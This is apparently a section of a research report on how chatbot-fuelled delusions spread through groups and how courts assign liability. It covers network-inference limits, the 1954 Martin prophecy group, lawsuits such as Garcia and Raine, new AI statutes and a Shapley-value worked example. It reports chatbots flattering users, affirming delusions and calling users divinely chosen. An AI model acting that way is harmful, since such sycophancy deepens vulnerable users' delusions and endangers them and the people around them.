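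The explanations differ in what would happen if someone restrained Joey. Ian would then be less likely to jump only if Joey influences him. Likewise, removing a leader protects the followers only if the leader was influencing them, which is what the counterfactual test is meant to determine.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data can't, in general, separate influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends, when nobody has measured the trait that draws them together. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends. Joey's past behaviour is a clue to his hidden traits, and so to Ian's, which affect what Ian does next. Joey's past behaviour therefore helps to predict Ian's future behaviour even if Ian never noticed it, and even after taking Ian's own past behaviour into account. More data of the same kind won't help, because identical patterns can arise with or without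 influence.

A made-up example shows how strong influence can appear to be when there is none. Suppose half the people on a forum are spiritual seekers, who have a 40% chance of coming to believe that their chatbot is awake, while everyone else has a 2% chance. People befriend only members of their own group, and nobody influences anybody. Someone whose friend believes then has a 38% chance of believing too, compared with 16% for someone whose friend doesn't, so having a believing friend would appear to more than double the risk.

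The direction of a relationship does not settle whether a leader influenced followers. Real influence should produce a lopsided pattern, since followers look to the leader more than the leader looks to them, but the same pattern can arise without influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people in which each person named one friend and nobody influenced anyone. People tended to be friends with others like themselves, and preferred to name friends near the middle of the range on a hidden trait. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the results were lopsided in the direction that real influence would predict, compared with about 50% for an unbiased test.

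Influence can also be mistaken for the effect of a shared trait. In another simulation, people began with random choices and then nearly always copied their neighbours, who tended to share a trait with them. The trait came to predict people's choices although it had no effect on those choices. Similarly, if the first convert happened to have lonely friends, loneliness could be common among the converts without having made anyone more susceptible. A leader's lawyer might then mistakenly argue that the converts were all lonely people who would have believed anything.

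Influence between members is also hard to distinguish from the effect of a common source. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this problem environmental confounding, because people with social ties also tend to share surroundings that could affect them all. For example, an update to a chatbot can reach every member of a group in the same week. A friend and the app can also both contribute, if the friend recommended the app and the app supplied the belief.

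Influence can still be identified in some ways despite the proof. Researchers can measure the hidden trait, or use what they know about the case to rule it out as the explanation. They can also look for someone who is just as similar to the member but could not have been influenced by the group, such as a person with the same interests who used the same chatbot in the same weeks and never met the others.

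An investigator with the group's messages often knows much more than a statistician with a network diagram, because the messages can show when members' beliefs match in detail. If two members both expect a revelation at 4:10 on the same morning, a shared temperament can explain the expectation but can't easily explain the matching time.

### Following one belief through several logs

| Evidence | What it can show | What could mislead |
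|---|---|---|
| Dated first mentions | Who had the idea before contact with whom | Conversations at dinner leave no record, and exports may use different time zones |
| A copied prompt | That two members used the same text, especially if it has the same typing errors | Both may have found it on a public forum |
| Unusual wording in one log before another | A possible route from one member to the other | The model may write the same phrase for many users |
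| The same belief in members who had never been in contact | That they did not get it from each other | They may have read the same posts or known the same person |

Dividing a belief into parts makes it easier to trace, because the parts may have different sources. For example, a group might believe that a "ninth gate" will open on 14 June and that members should sell their cars to prepare.

On 2 May, Ben's chatbot mentions the ninth gate, and he posts the reply in the group chat. Carla pastes his post into her own chatbot, which adds the date. She passes this on, and on 8 May the leader, Anna, tells everyone to sell their cars. Dev joins on 10 May and sells his car two days later. His log shows that his chatbot had mentioned the ninth gate on 28 April, before he had any contact with the group.

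Dev can't have got the idea of the gate from Ben. He more likely got it from the model or from something both men had read. The date came from Carla's chatbot and reached Dev through the group. The instruction to sell came from Anna, unless her log shows that a chatbot suggested it first. Her instruction is most directly connected to the loss of Dev's car, but he might have ignored it if he hadn't already believed in the gate. Several contributors could therefore pass the counterfactual test.

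A phrase shared by two members is stronger evidence that one copied the other if the model rarely writes it. Suppose an investigator runs 200 fresh conversations on similar subjects and "ninth gate" appears in one of them. If copying would always reproduce the phrase, a match is about 200 times more likely when one member copied another than when each got it separately from the model. If the phrase appears in 60 of the 200 conversations, the match is only about three times more likely under copying. Common spiralist words such as "recursion" are probably closer to the second case. The fresh conversations should resemble the member's own, because what she had already written could make the model more likely to use the phrase.

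### Believers, profiteers and recruits who recruit

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed extraterrestrials were telling her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) reconstructs what happened from archives and magazines of the time.

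The Laugheads had taken up UFOs and the occult before they met Martin, so prior similarity explains some of the beliefs they shared with her. She gave them the prediction of a flood and its date. They then spread her prophecy through their discussion group. Charles also sent announcements to the press, and Lillian mailed out copies of the messages.

The Laugheads were among the main reasons that others believed the prophecy, but it also harmed them. Charles lost his job shortly before the predicted flood because he had promoted Martin's teachings too aggressively. He then faced accusations of insanity, and a court took custody of their youngest daughter.

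Martin's part in Charles losing his job is uncertain. The university had dismissed him once before he met her, for promoting his beliefs, and later rehired him. He might have lost the job again without her, though her deadline probably made him more insistent.

An investigator should record what other people did to a recruit separately from what she did to the people she recruited. Her own injury doesn't undo the harm to them, though it may reduce her blame, particularly if she was deluded at the time. How much it does can differ from one recruit to the next. For example, she may have sincerely believed the prophecy when she brought in her sister in April, but had serious doubts by July, when she asked a colleague for money.

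A leader's sincerity also affects blame, as it did with Lawrence Ray, but money alone is poor evidence that a leader invented a prophecy. Some of Martin's followers helped pay for her flight from the Midwest and her living expenses, and one observer noted that this was not a contribution to the sect's cause. Her husband thought she lived for publicity, a reward that financial records wouldn't show.

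Better evidence would be that a leader tells followers one thing and other people another. Suppose a leader jokes to a friend that the chatbot's prophecies are made up, then instructs the chatbot to ask doubters for donations. If the messages and the earlier instructions survive, their dates could show that the leader knew the prophecies were made up before adding the instruction about donations.

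### The observers who joined the group

Martin's group is famous because three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined it with several paid observers, all posing as believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that after the flood failed to arrive, the committed members kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had hardly done before. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which describes how people try to reduce the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

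Kelly examined newly unsealed research notes in Festinger's papers and concluded that the book is largely false. The group had been recruiting for months before the deadline. It soon dissolved, and Martin backed away from the prophecy in a magazine published in 1955.

The notes also show how much the observers influenced the group they were studying. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as a spiritual authority, and Riecken told members that he belonged to two mystical brotherhoods. Another observer, Liz Williams, invented a dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood, and later pretended to channel messages from extraterrestrials. Martin described the arrival of Williams and a fellow observer in detail, and the researchers noted that she took it as "independent confirmation". According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers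 made up a third of the group.

Riecken also took part in the most important scene. When no saucer came, Martin produced a message to explain the failure. Riecken mocked it and walked out, and Charles Laughead followed him. Riecken asked for help with his doubts, and Laughead gave a speech saying he had given up too much to doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began writing a new message, which said that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

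Kelly attributes both the speech and the new message to Riecken. The notes support the claim that he prompted them, but Martin had tried to explain away the failure before he intervened. Without him, she might well have settled on another explanation. Riecken probably affected what she wrote and when, and perhaps whether the group accepted it, more than whether she tried to explain the failure at all.

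Kelly's evidence that the observers interfered is very strong because it comes from their own notes. His evidence that belief in the prophecy died out is good for Martin but weaker for the others. He found no record that the Laugheads ever recanted, and relies instead on their later silence about the prophecy. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly could have paid more attention to how their commitment to UFOs deepened. Gulyas also doubts that the study's flaws weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance much.

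Investigators should avoid influencing the group themselves. Someone who joins a spiralist forum with a fake awakening story gives the other members another apparent witness. Reading existing posts or testing a copy of the chatbot in a separate account avoids this. Anyone who has already taken part should keep a dated record of what they said and leave themselves out when counting believers.

Relatives can also affect the evidence. A brother who plays along to stay close may sound like a convert, and if he argues with the chatbot through his sister's account, his messages become part of her log and perhaps of its memory. He should note when he does this. But keeping the record clean is never a reason to delay getting help. When a child welfare worker visited the Laugheads' home, Williams told her to stop investigating and check with her superiors, who told her to drop it.

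Publicity can also change a group. Riecken noted that newspaper stories had led to a great deal of recruiting, and Laughead was delighted with attention he thought a million dollars couldn't buy. A reporter who publishes a persona's name, or a prompt that produces it, may send it new followers. The article may also give later witnesses the same vocabulary, so an investigator should record its publication date and give more weight to matching accounts written before it appeared.

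## Applying the legal tests to developers, deployers and users

Tracing a belief from member to member doesn't establish who is legally liable for the harm. In a civil claim against a company, the claimant can lose on any of five issues: whether the chatbot is a product or the company owed a duty of care, whether the design was defective or careless, whether the design caused the harm, whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether someone's later act broke the chain of causation. The court also considers who shares the fault.

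Most of the suits so far are American, and the rulings have mainly concerned whether the cases can proceed. The most detailed ruling came after 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III killed himself in February 2024. He had spent ten months talking to Character.AI chatbots, mostly ones imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed all but one of her claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling shows that such claims can be legally valid, but not that the chatbots caused his death.

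### Product, service or speech

Under strict product liability, a claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that this law doesn't apply to ChatGPT because ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families suing OpenAI reply that their claims are about design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

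Courts don't usually treat words or ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. In Garcia's case, Judge Anne Conway held that Character.AI is a product to the extent that the claims arise from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering.

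The line between design and speech is easy to apply to a missing age check but hard to apply to flattery. A chatbot that calls a man a prophet harms him through words, but its general tendency to agree with users is arguably part of its design. The design argument would be stronger if replayed conversations showed the same agreement with many users on many subjects, and weaker if the case involved only one peculiar prophecy.

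A claimant whose product liability claim fails can still sue for negligence. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features, although the court had declined to extend product liability to social media.

Negligence requires a duty of care. Judge Conway found that the company had one because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company was in a position to control. She did not base this duty on custody, which can require a Florida hospital to prevent a patient's suicide, because she found no authority for treating control over an app as custody of its user. Her reasoning about foreseeable risk could also cover members of a group, though she was not considering one.

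The companies' broadest defence is free speech. They argued in *Garcia* that users have a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot writes. Judge Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The companies had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. OpenAI has since raised a free speech defence in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow is contesting it.

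A free speech defence might be stronger for the maker of a custom chatbot than for the company. A meditation teacher who writes her doctrine into the instructions is clearly expressing something, whereas nobody chose to express the chatbot's claim that one student is the master's true heir. But free speech would not protect the teacher if she were sued for defrauding her students.

Platform immunity comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is a weak defence for a chatbot's replies, because the company's own model writes them. The defence might be stronger for instructions that a custom chatbot's maker wrote. But Garcia alleged that even user-made characters depend mainly on Character.AI's programming and training. If so, the maker's few lines would not account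 for most of what a follower reads. Judge Conway's order does not discuss Section 230.

### Was the design defective or careless?

California courts have two tests for a defective design. One is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is whether the design's risks outweighed its benefits. Under this second test, once a claimant shows that the design caused an injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

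The lawyers behind seven suits filed in November 2025 listed the alleged defects in a memorandum that accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026): persistent memory, humanlike expressions of empathy, heightened sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. They also allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, as Fortune (2025) reported.

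Sycophancy is much easier to challenge legally than constant availability or memory. Many products are available all day, and memory has obvious uses, but a company can hardly defend false agreement as a benefit, and other models of the time showed less of it.

In its November 2025 answer to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, OpenAI blamed his misuse of ChatGPT in breach of its terms. It also said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In California, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was so unusual that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will find it hard to argue this about users who confided in ChatGPT in ordinary ways, particularly for harm after October 2025, when it published estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning. The argument is stronger against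 someone who kept rewriting prompts to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

A product can also be defective because it lacked a warning. Judge Conway noted that such a claim fails if the user never read the warnings provided or already knew the risk. Garcia's claim survived because she said she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known of its dangers. In a group, one member may have read a warning that the others never saw, so each member would need to show separately what a better warning would have changed.

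Someone who never used the chatbot may still have a claim. Judge Conway cited an earlier Florida decision that extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a defective car. A wife who hears the chatbot's replies at dinner and puts her savings into her husband's cure might count as a bystander. She would have difficulty recovering the savings, because product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, but not purely financial loss. If she also had a breakdown, she would have a better claim for that than for the savings.

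Judge Conway dismissed only one claim against these defendants, which was for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida this claim usually requires offensive physical contact, and the defendant must have directed the conduct at the person suing or done it in their presence. Parents who learned only later what a chatbot had told their daughter would probably fail for the same reason.

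### Proving cause to a court

In California, the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm. It need not be the only cause, but it usually doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it, so this test is close to the counterfactual test.

Companies will probably point to a claimant's earlier illness. OpenAI's answer to the Raines' suit stated that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a July 2026 suit in which the plaintiff has bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions. An earlier illness does not defeat such a claim, because American courts hold that a defendant takes victims as it finds them. But a company that worsened an existing psychosis would owe damages only for the harm it added, so medical records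 from before the heavy use affect both whether a claimant wins and how much he can recover.

Claimants will need expert witnesses to connect a chatbot to an illness, and judges decide whether a jury may hear them. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have considered whether anyone has tested an expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs and how widely scientists accept it. Since December 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has explicitly required the side offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets its requirements. California judges also exclude speculative opinions, and they require new scientific techniques to be generally accepted.

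*Daubert* concerned a drug that parents blamed for birth defects. When the case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. No such figure exists for chatbots, so if a court insisted on one, claims over AI-associated delusions would probably fail for now, even where the chat logs were damning. Many courts allow a doctor to infer the cause in one patient by ruling out the alternatives, but the doctor first needs a sound basis for saying that chatbots can cause this kind of harm.

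An expert who relies on software to code the logs will face questions about false positives like those in Moore and colleagues' study. A witness who has personally read every message she relies on would be much harder to exclude. None of the chatbot rulings described here has tested these rules.

### Foreseeable harm and later acts

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's negligence and the death. One of California's exceptions applies when the negligence left the person unable to resist the suicidal impulse. A claimant therefore has a stronger answer to this defence if they argue that a chatbot caused psychosis than if they argue only that it was unkind.

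A human adviser may be even less likely to be held liable on such a claim. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had counselled. A leader who gave spiritual advice would try to rely on that decision, and a company might compare its chatbot to the pastors. The leader's comparison is stronger because the company, unlike the church, sells a product designed to seem affectionate to millions of people.

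Third-party suits most closely resemble group cases because the harm reached the victim through someone else's use of the chatbot. Suzanne Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself, and both estates are suing OpenAI. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him that he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. It has to prove that the chatbot's replies influenced him and that his resulting beliefs led him to kill her.

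In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to make the son's federal case wait for the state proceedings, which include his mother's. According to the Daily Journal, he thought failure-to-warn claims depend on which risks the company knew about, and that the risk to other people may differ from the risk of self-harm. A company that knew some users became suicidal did not necessarily know that others would become violent or recruit their friends. In a case about a group, documents about shared delusions would therefore be more useful than documents about suicide.

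A company's knowledge of a particular account may matter even more. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families have sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because the company flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but did not tell the authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes later complaints alleging that public relations executives overruled the safety team's recommendation to report the account. OpenAI disputes this version of its decision. In the Florida State case, by contrast, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

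In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman whose former boyfriend allegedly harassed her says that ChatGPT fuelled his delusions about her. Her claims include negligent entrustment, for which the usual example is lending a car to someone who is obviously drunk. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May. A relative who feared a deluded leader could ask for a similar order without waiting years for a court to decide who was at fault.

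A company's best argument in a group case may be that the leader's own wrongdoing broke the chain of causation, but a later crime does not always break it. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing after him forced another driver off the road. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because it could have foreseen the reckless driving. On that reasoning, a company might foresee that a believer would persuade his wife to spend money on his mission. The company would find it much harder to foresee that someone like Lawrence Ray would use the chatbot's prophecies to make followers work without pay.

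### Suppliers, leaders and deluded users

Garcia also sued Google, which had not released the app. She alleged that Google contributed its technology to Character.AI's model and provided the computing services needed to run it. Judge Conway held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component. This part of the claim would have failed if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had published, because supplying an idea would not be enough.

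The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the harm to proceed. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia relied on Google's internal warnings about an earlier model and on services Google had tailored to the start-up. According to Futurism, Google said it did not "create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it. The parties settled before either side had to prove its account. The ruling still gives claimants a reason to sue a developer whose model runs inside another company's companion app, although a standard service open to any customer would be weaker evidence of substantial help.

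Where several defendants are liable in California, each may have to pay all of a claimant's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages. Each pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. If a leader has no money, the company might therefore have to cover her share of the hospital bills but not her share of the damages for suffering. A member's own carelessness can reduce what he recovers.

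Mental illness does not necessarily excuse someone from civil liability. Under California's Civil Code, a person of "unsound mind" is liable for harming someone, but can owe punitive damages only if he could have known that the act was wrong. A deluded founder who carelessly injured a follower might therefore owe her compensation, even if few people would blame him. Recruiting her by sincerely telling her about a revelation, as one might tell a friend, is not in itself a legal wrong.

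### Where the suits stand

On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that twelve suits against OpenAI proceed together so that one judge could handle their common questions. The twelve include *Raine*, the seven suits of November 2025 and the suit by Adams's estate. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines and Adams's estate opposed it. The order paused arguments over whether the complaints were legally adequate until a new judge took over, and it did not decide liability.

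Five of the eight suits in the original request concern deaths, and two of the dead were minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By 1 December, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman.

| Suit | What a court has decided | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The claims could proceed on a product and a negligence theory, including against Google | Nothing, because the parties settled before a ruling on the facts |
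| *Raine*, the November 2025 suits, Adams's estate and other coordinated cases | They should proceed together | Product or service, duty, defect and cause |
| Soelberg's estate | The federal case need not wait for the state cases | Whether OpenAI is liable |
| *Jane Doe v. OpenAI* | A temporary order to keep the account locked | Whether OpenAI is liable |
| Tumbler Ridge and Florida State shootings | No reported decision on liability | Duty to outsiders, foreseeability and, in the Florida case, free speech |

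Mondaq concludes, fairly, that courts have not adopted a general duty or theory of defect for AI. Citing *Garcia* as proof that chatbots are products therefore overstates one trial judge's ruling, which other courts do not have to follow.

Complaints have become more varied in 2026. Paul Hebert, who wrote a book on dependency, sued in May over psychological harm. Tech Observer notes that his complaint, unlike most of the coordinated suits, is not mainly about psychosis. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor sued in July over medical advice "often couched with spiritual guidance", which he says led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. A court could decide his case without judging anyone's religion, because it can assess the medical advice separately from the spiritual guidance.

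Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also accuse it of using sycophancy to build dependency and of encouraging delusions. A state can often win a consumer-protection case without proving that the product made a particular person ill, which is the hardest question in the private suits. A victory for the states would therefore do little to show what happened to one member of a group.

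None of these suits concerns a group that shared beliefs about a chatbot. The third-party suits would help such a group's members only in linking one user's chatbot use to another person's harm. Courts have much more experience with human leaders.

### The law on human control

In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988), two former members of the Unification Church sued over their recruitment. They alleged that recruiters had hidden their connection with the church until the recruits could no longer choose independently. The California Supreme Court held that freedom of religion did not bar their fraud claims, and it revived one plaintiff's attempt to recover a $6,000 gift. But it rejected the claim for false imprisonment, because the plaintiffs alleged that only the threat of divine punishment, which is a religious belief, had kept them from leaving.

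The case suggests that a leader with a custom chatbot would be most exposed to liability for lying about where its words come from. Suppose the meditation teacher tells her students that a dead master is speaking freely through the chatbot, when she wrote his words into its instructions. A student who gave money because of that lie could plausibly claim fraud. If the teacher only warned that doubters would suffer in their next life, a court would probably not hold her liable. Her sincerity therefore matters more in a fraud claim than in judging whether she controlled anyone.

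The court in *Molko* noted that experts disagreed about brainwashing and left the dispute for trial. Two years later, in *United States v. Fishman* (1990), a federal judge in California kept most expert testimony on brainwashing out of a criminal case. Steven Fishman, charged with mail fraud, argued that he was insane at the time because the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. The judge excluded testimony about thought reform from Margaret Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe because scientists did not generally accept their theory as applied to religious groups that used no physical force.

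*Fishman* is a good reason not to build a case on the word "brainwashing", although it does not bind other courts and concerned a defendant trying to escape blame rather than a victim seeking compensation. Prosecutors have other options. For example, the federal forced-labour law that helped to convict Lawrence Ray covers threats of serious psychological, financial or reputational harm.

England and Wales have had an offence of controlling or coercive behaviour since December 2015, with a maximum sentence of five years. The behaviour must be repeated or continuous and have a serious effect, such as making the victim fear violence on at least two occasions, or causing distress that disrupts daily life. The two people must also be "personally connected", which means relatives, or present or former partners. The offence could therefore cover a husband who uses a chatbot to control his wife,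 but not a teacher who does the same to an unrelated student, even if they live in the same house. A chatbot cannot commit the offence, even if it seems like a partner to its user.

France has no such limit. Its law of 10 May 2024 made it a crime to place or keep someone in a state of psychological or physical subjection through serious or repeated pressure, or through techniques likely to impair judgement. The subjection must seriously damage the person's health or lead them to do something seriously harmful to themselves. The basic penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. Penalties are higher for offences committed online or by the leader of a group that exploits subjection.

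This fits a controlling group much better than the English offence does, but "techniques likely to impair judgement" raises the same scientific dispute as brainwashing. Repeated pressure is easier to prove, because prosecutors can point to the messages. They would also need to show that a person, or a company acting through its representatives, was responsible for the pressure, so the law would fit poorly if a persona began flattering users without anyone's instruction.

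### New rules for companies

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates "companion chatbots", which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it could cover a general chatbot not sold as a companion, though some uses, such as customer service, are exempt. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

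Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the law imposes no duty to challenge delusions or avoid sycophancy. A chatbot could tell six adults that they are prophets without violating the law, provided they knew it was an AI and none of them mentioned suicide. Repeated reminders that they are talking to an AI might not help believers much, since spiralists already know this and disagree about what it means.

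AB 316, which took effect on the same day, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The wording covers the company and probably the maker of a custom chatbot. The teacher could not escape a claim by saying that the machine invented the true heir on its own. However, AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute cause and foreseeability or blame other people. Both laws came too late for most of the documented cases, which began in 2025, because courts presume that a new statute does not apply to earlier events.

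The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles several points that American courts are still debating. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products placed on the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. A diagnosed psychosis would count, but unhappiness or lost savings alone would not.

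The Directive also helps claimants prove their case. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant material, possibly including hidden instructions and safety flags. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. They would help claimants most when the logs show signs of a defect but nobody outside the company can test the model.

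For groups, the Directive's most important rule may be that a company's liability to a victim does not shrink because someone else also contributed to the harm. A follower could recover full compensation from the company even if her leader was partly responsible, and the company could then pursue the leader. The follower's own fault can still reduce her compensation. The Directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so lawyers in Europe, as in America, may argue about whether a prophecy came from defective software or was merely information.

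### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A valid claim may be worth little if the company has no money. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company as saying that high costs, along with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it unable to support the business. The lawsuits were therefore only one of several reasons the company gave.

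Bankruptcy automatically pauses private lawsuits against the company. People who say the company harmed them must instead file a claim by the court's deadline, and someone who discovers the harm later may be too late. Injured users and families with unpaid settlements usually have unsecured claims, so secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first. Insurance may provide more money than the company's remaining assets.

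The pause does not normally protect other defendants. A claimant could still sue Google or the founders, so Judge Conway's ruling on suppliers matters more now than when she made it. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in the Purdue Pharma bankruptcy, a reorganisation plan also cannot release these defendants from liability without the claimants' consent. State regulators can generally keep enforcing the law against the company, though they cannot simply collect money from it ahead of other creditors.

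The company's December 2026 announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, reports a winning bid of over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. That money would have to cover far more than the injury claims. A buyer in such a sale can usually take the assets without the seller's existing liabilities, so the new owner probably would not have to pay claimants for what chatbots wrote before the sale.

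Users' chat records are among the assets in Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general told the court on 14 October that any sale must address safety and privacy. They reserved the right to object, and 42 of them later opposed the sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Character.AI says the buyer will receive user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

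Leaving minors' data out of the sale protects their privacy, but if nobody keeps those records afterward, a family could lose the only complete copy of what a chatbot told their child. Claimants can ask the bankruptcy court to order the company and the buyer to preserve relevant records, including the settings that a character's maker wrote. Members who still have access to their accounts should download their chats without waiting for the court to decide.

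## Dividing responsibility in a worked case

No documented case has enough evidence to divide responsibility for a group's harm from start to finish, so the case below is invented, including its people and numbers.

Laura runs a small online group for interpreting dreams. In January she asks a small app company to make a wise guide that her followers can talk to. The company licenses a model from a large developer, writes instructions for a persona called the Keeper and gives it a memory of past conversations. Laura sends the link to four followers, Tom, Ines, Rosa and Marcus, and tells them the Keeper has chosen them. By April, Tom and Ines are in hospital, each convinced that a gate between worlds will open if they fall asleep. Their medical bills and lost wages come to $100,000.

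Comparing this case with known ones helps little, because the closest match, Robert Edward Grant's The Architect, involved no documented injury. Laura seems to have persuaded her followers rather than controlled them, since she did nothing to stop Rosa from leaving after a week. Medical records show that Ines had a psychotic episode five years earlier and that Tom had no history of mental illness. Both were well in January.

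In the logs, the Keeper brings up the gate with Tom unprompted. Ines heard about it from Laura, then kept asking for new replies until the Keeper confirmed it. In replays, the claim is much rarer with a model that pushes back, and also when the persona and memory are removed. Tom and Ines hardly ever spoke, so neither convinced the other. The law determines whom they can sue, but a jury would have to decide how much each defendant contributed.

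### Scoring every combination

The investigator is left with three contributors: the model's sycophancy (D), for which the developer is responsible; Laura's recruiting (L); and the custom persona and memory (P), for which the app company is responsible. D is compared with a model that pushes back, and P with the plain app. The investigator then estimates how much harm each combination of contributors would have caused.

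| Contributors present | Harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| D | 10 |
| L | 20 |
| P | 0 |
| D and L | 50 |
| D and P | 20 |
| L and P | 30 |
| D, L and P | 100 |

Each point represents $1,000. Only the last row describes what happened. The score of 30 for L and P, for example, is an estimate of the harm if Laura had recruited the same four people to the Keeper but the model had pushed back. Replays can inform some of these scores, but they can't show how Tom would have reacted. For the rows without L, the investigator has to imagine that the four found the chatbot by themselves.

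Removing one contributor at a time gives an estimate of how much harm each one's absence would have prevented. Without D the harm would have been 30, so D made a difference of 70. The same subtraction gives 80 for L and 50 for P. These figures can't be shares of responsibility, because they add up to 200, twice the harm that occurred. Much of the harm needed more than one contributor, and the subtraction counts it again for each. Halving the figures would make them add up, but would ignore what each contributor does in the smaller combinations.

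### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide the results of joint action. When it is applied to harm, contributors join one at a time, and each is assigned the harm it adds on joining. Because the order is arbitrary, each contributor's final share is the average of the harm it adds across every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Added by D | Added by L | Added by P |
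|---|---|---|---|
| D, L, P | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| D, P, L | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| L, D, P | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| L, P, D | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| P, D, L | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| P, L, D | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| **Average** | **35** | **45** | **20** |

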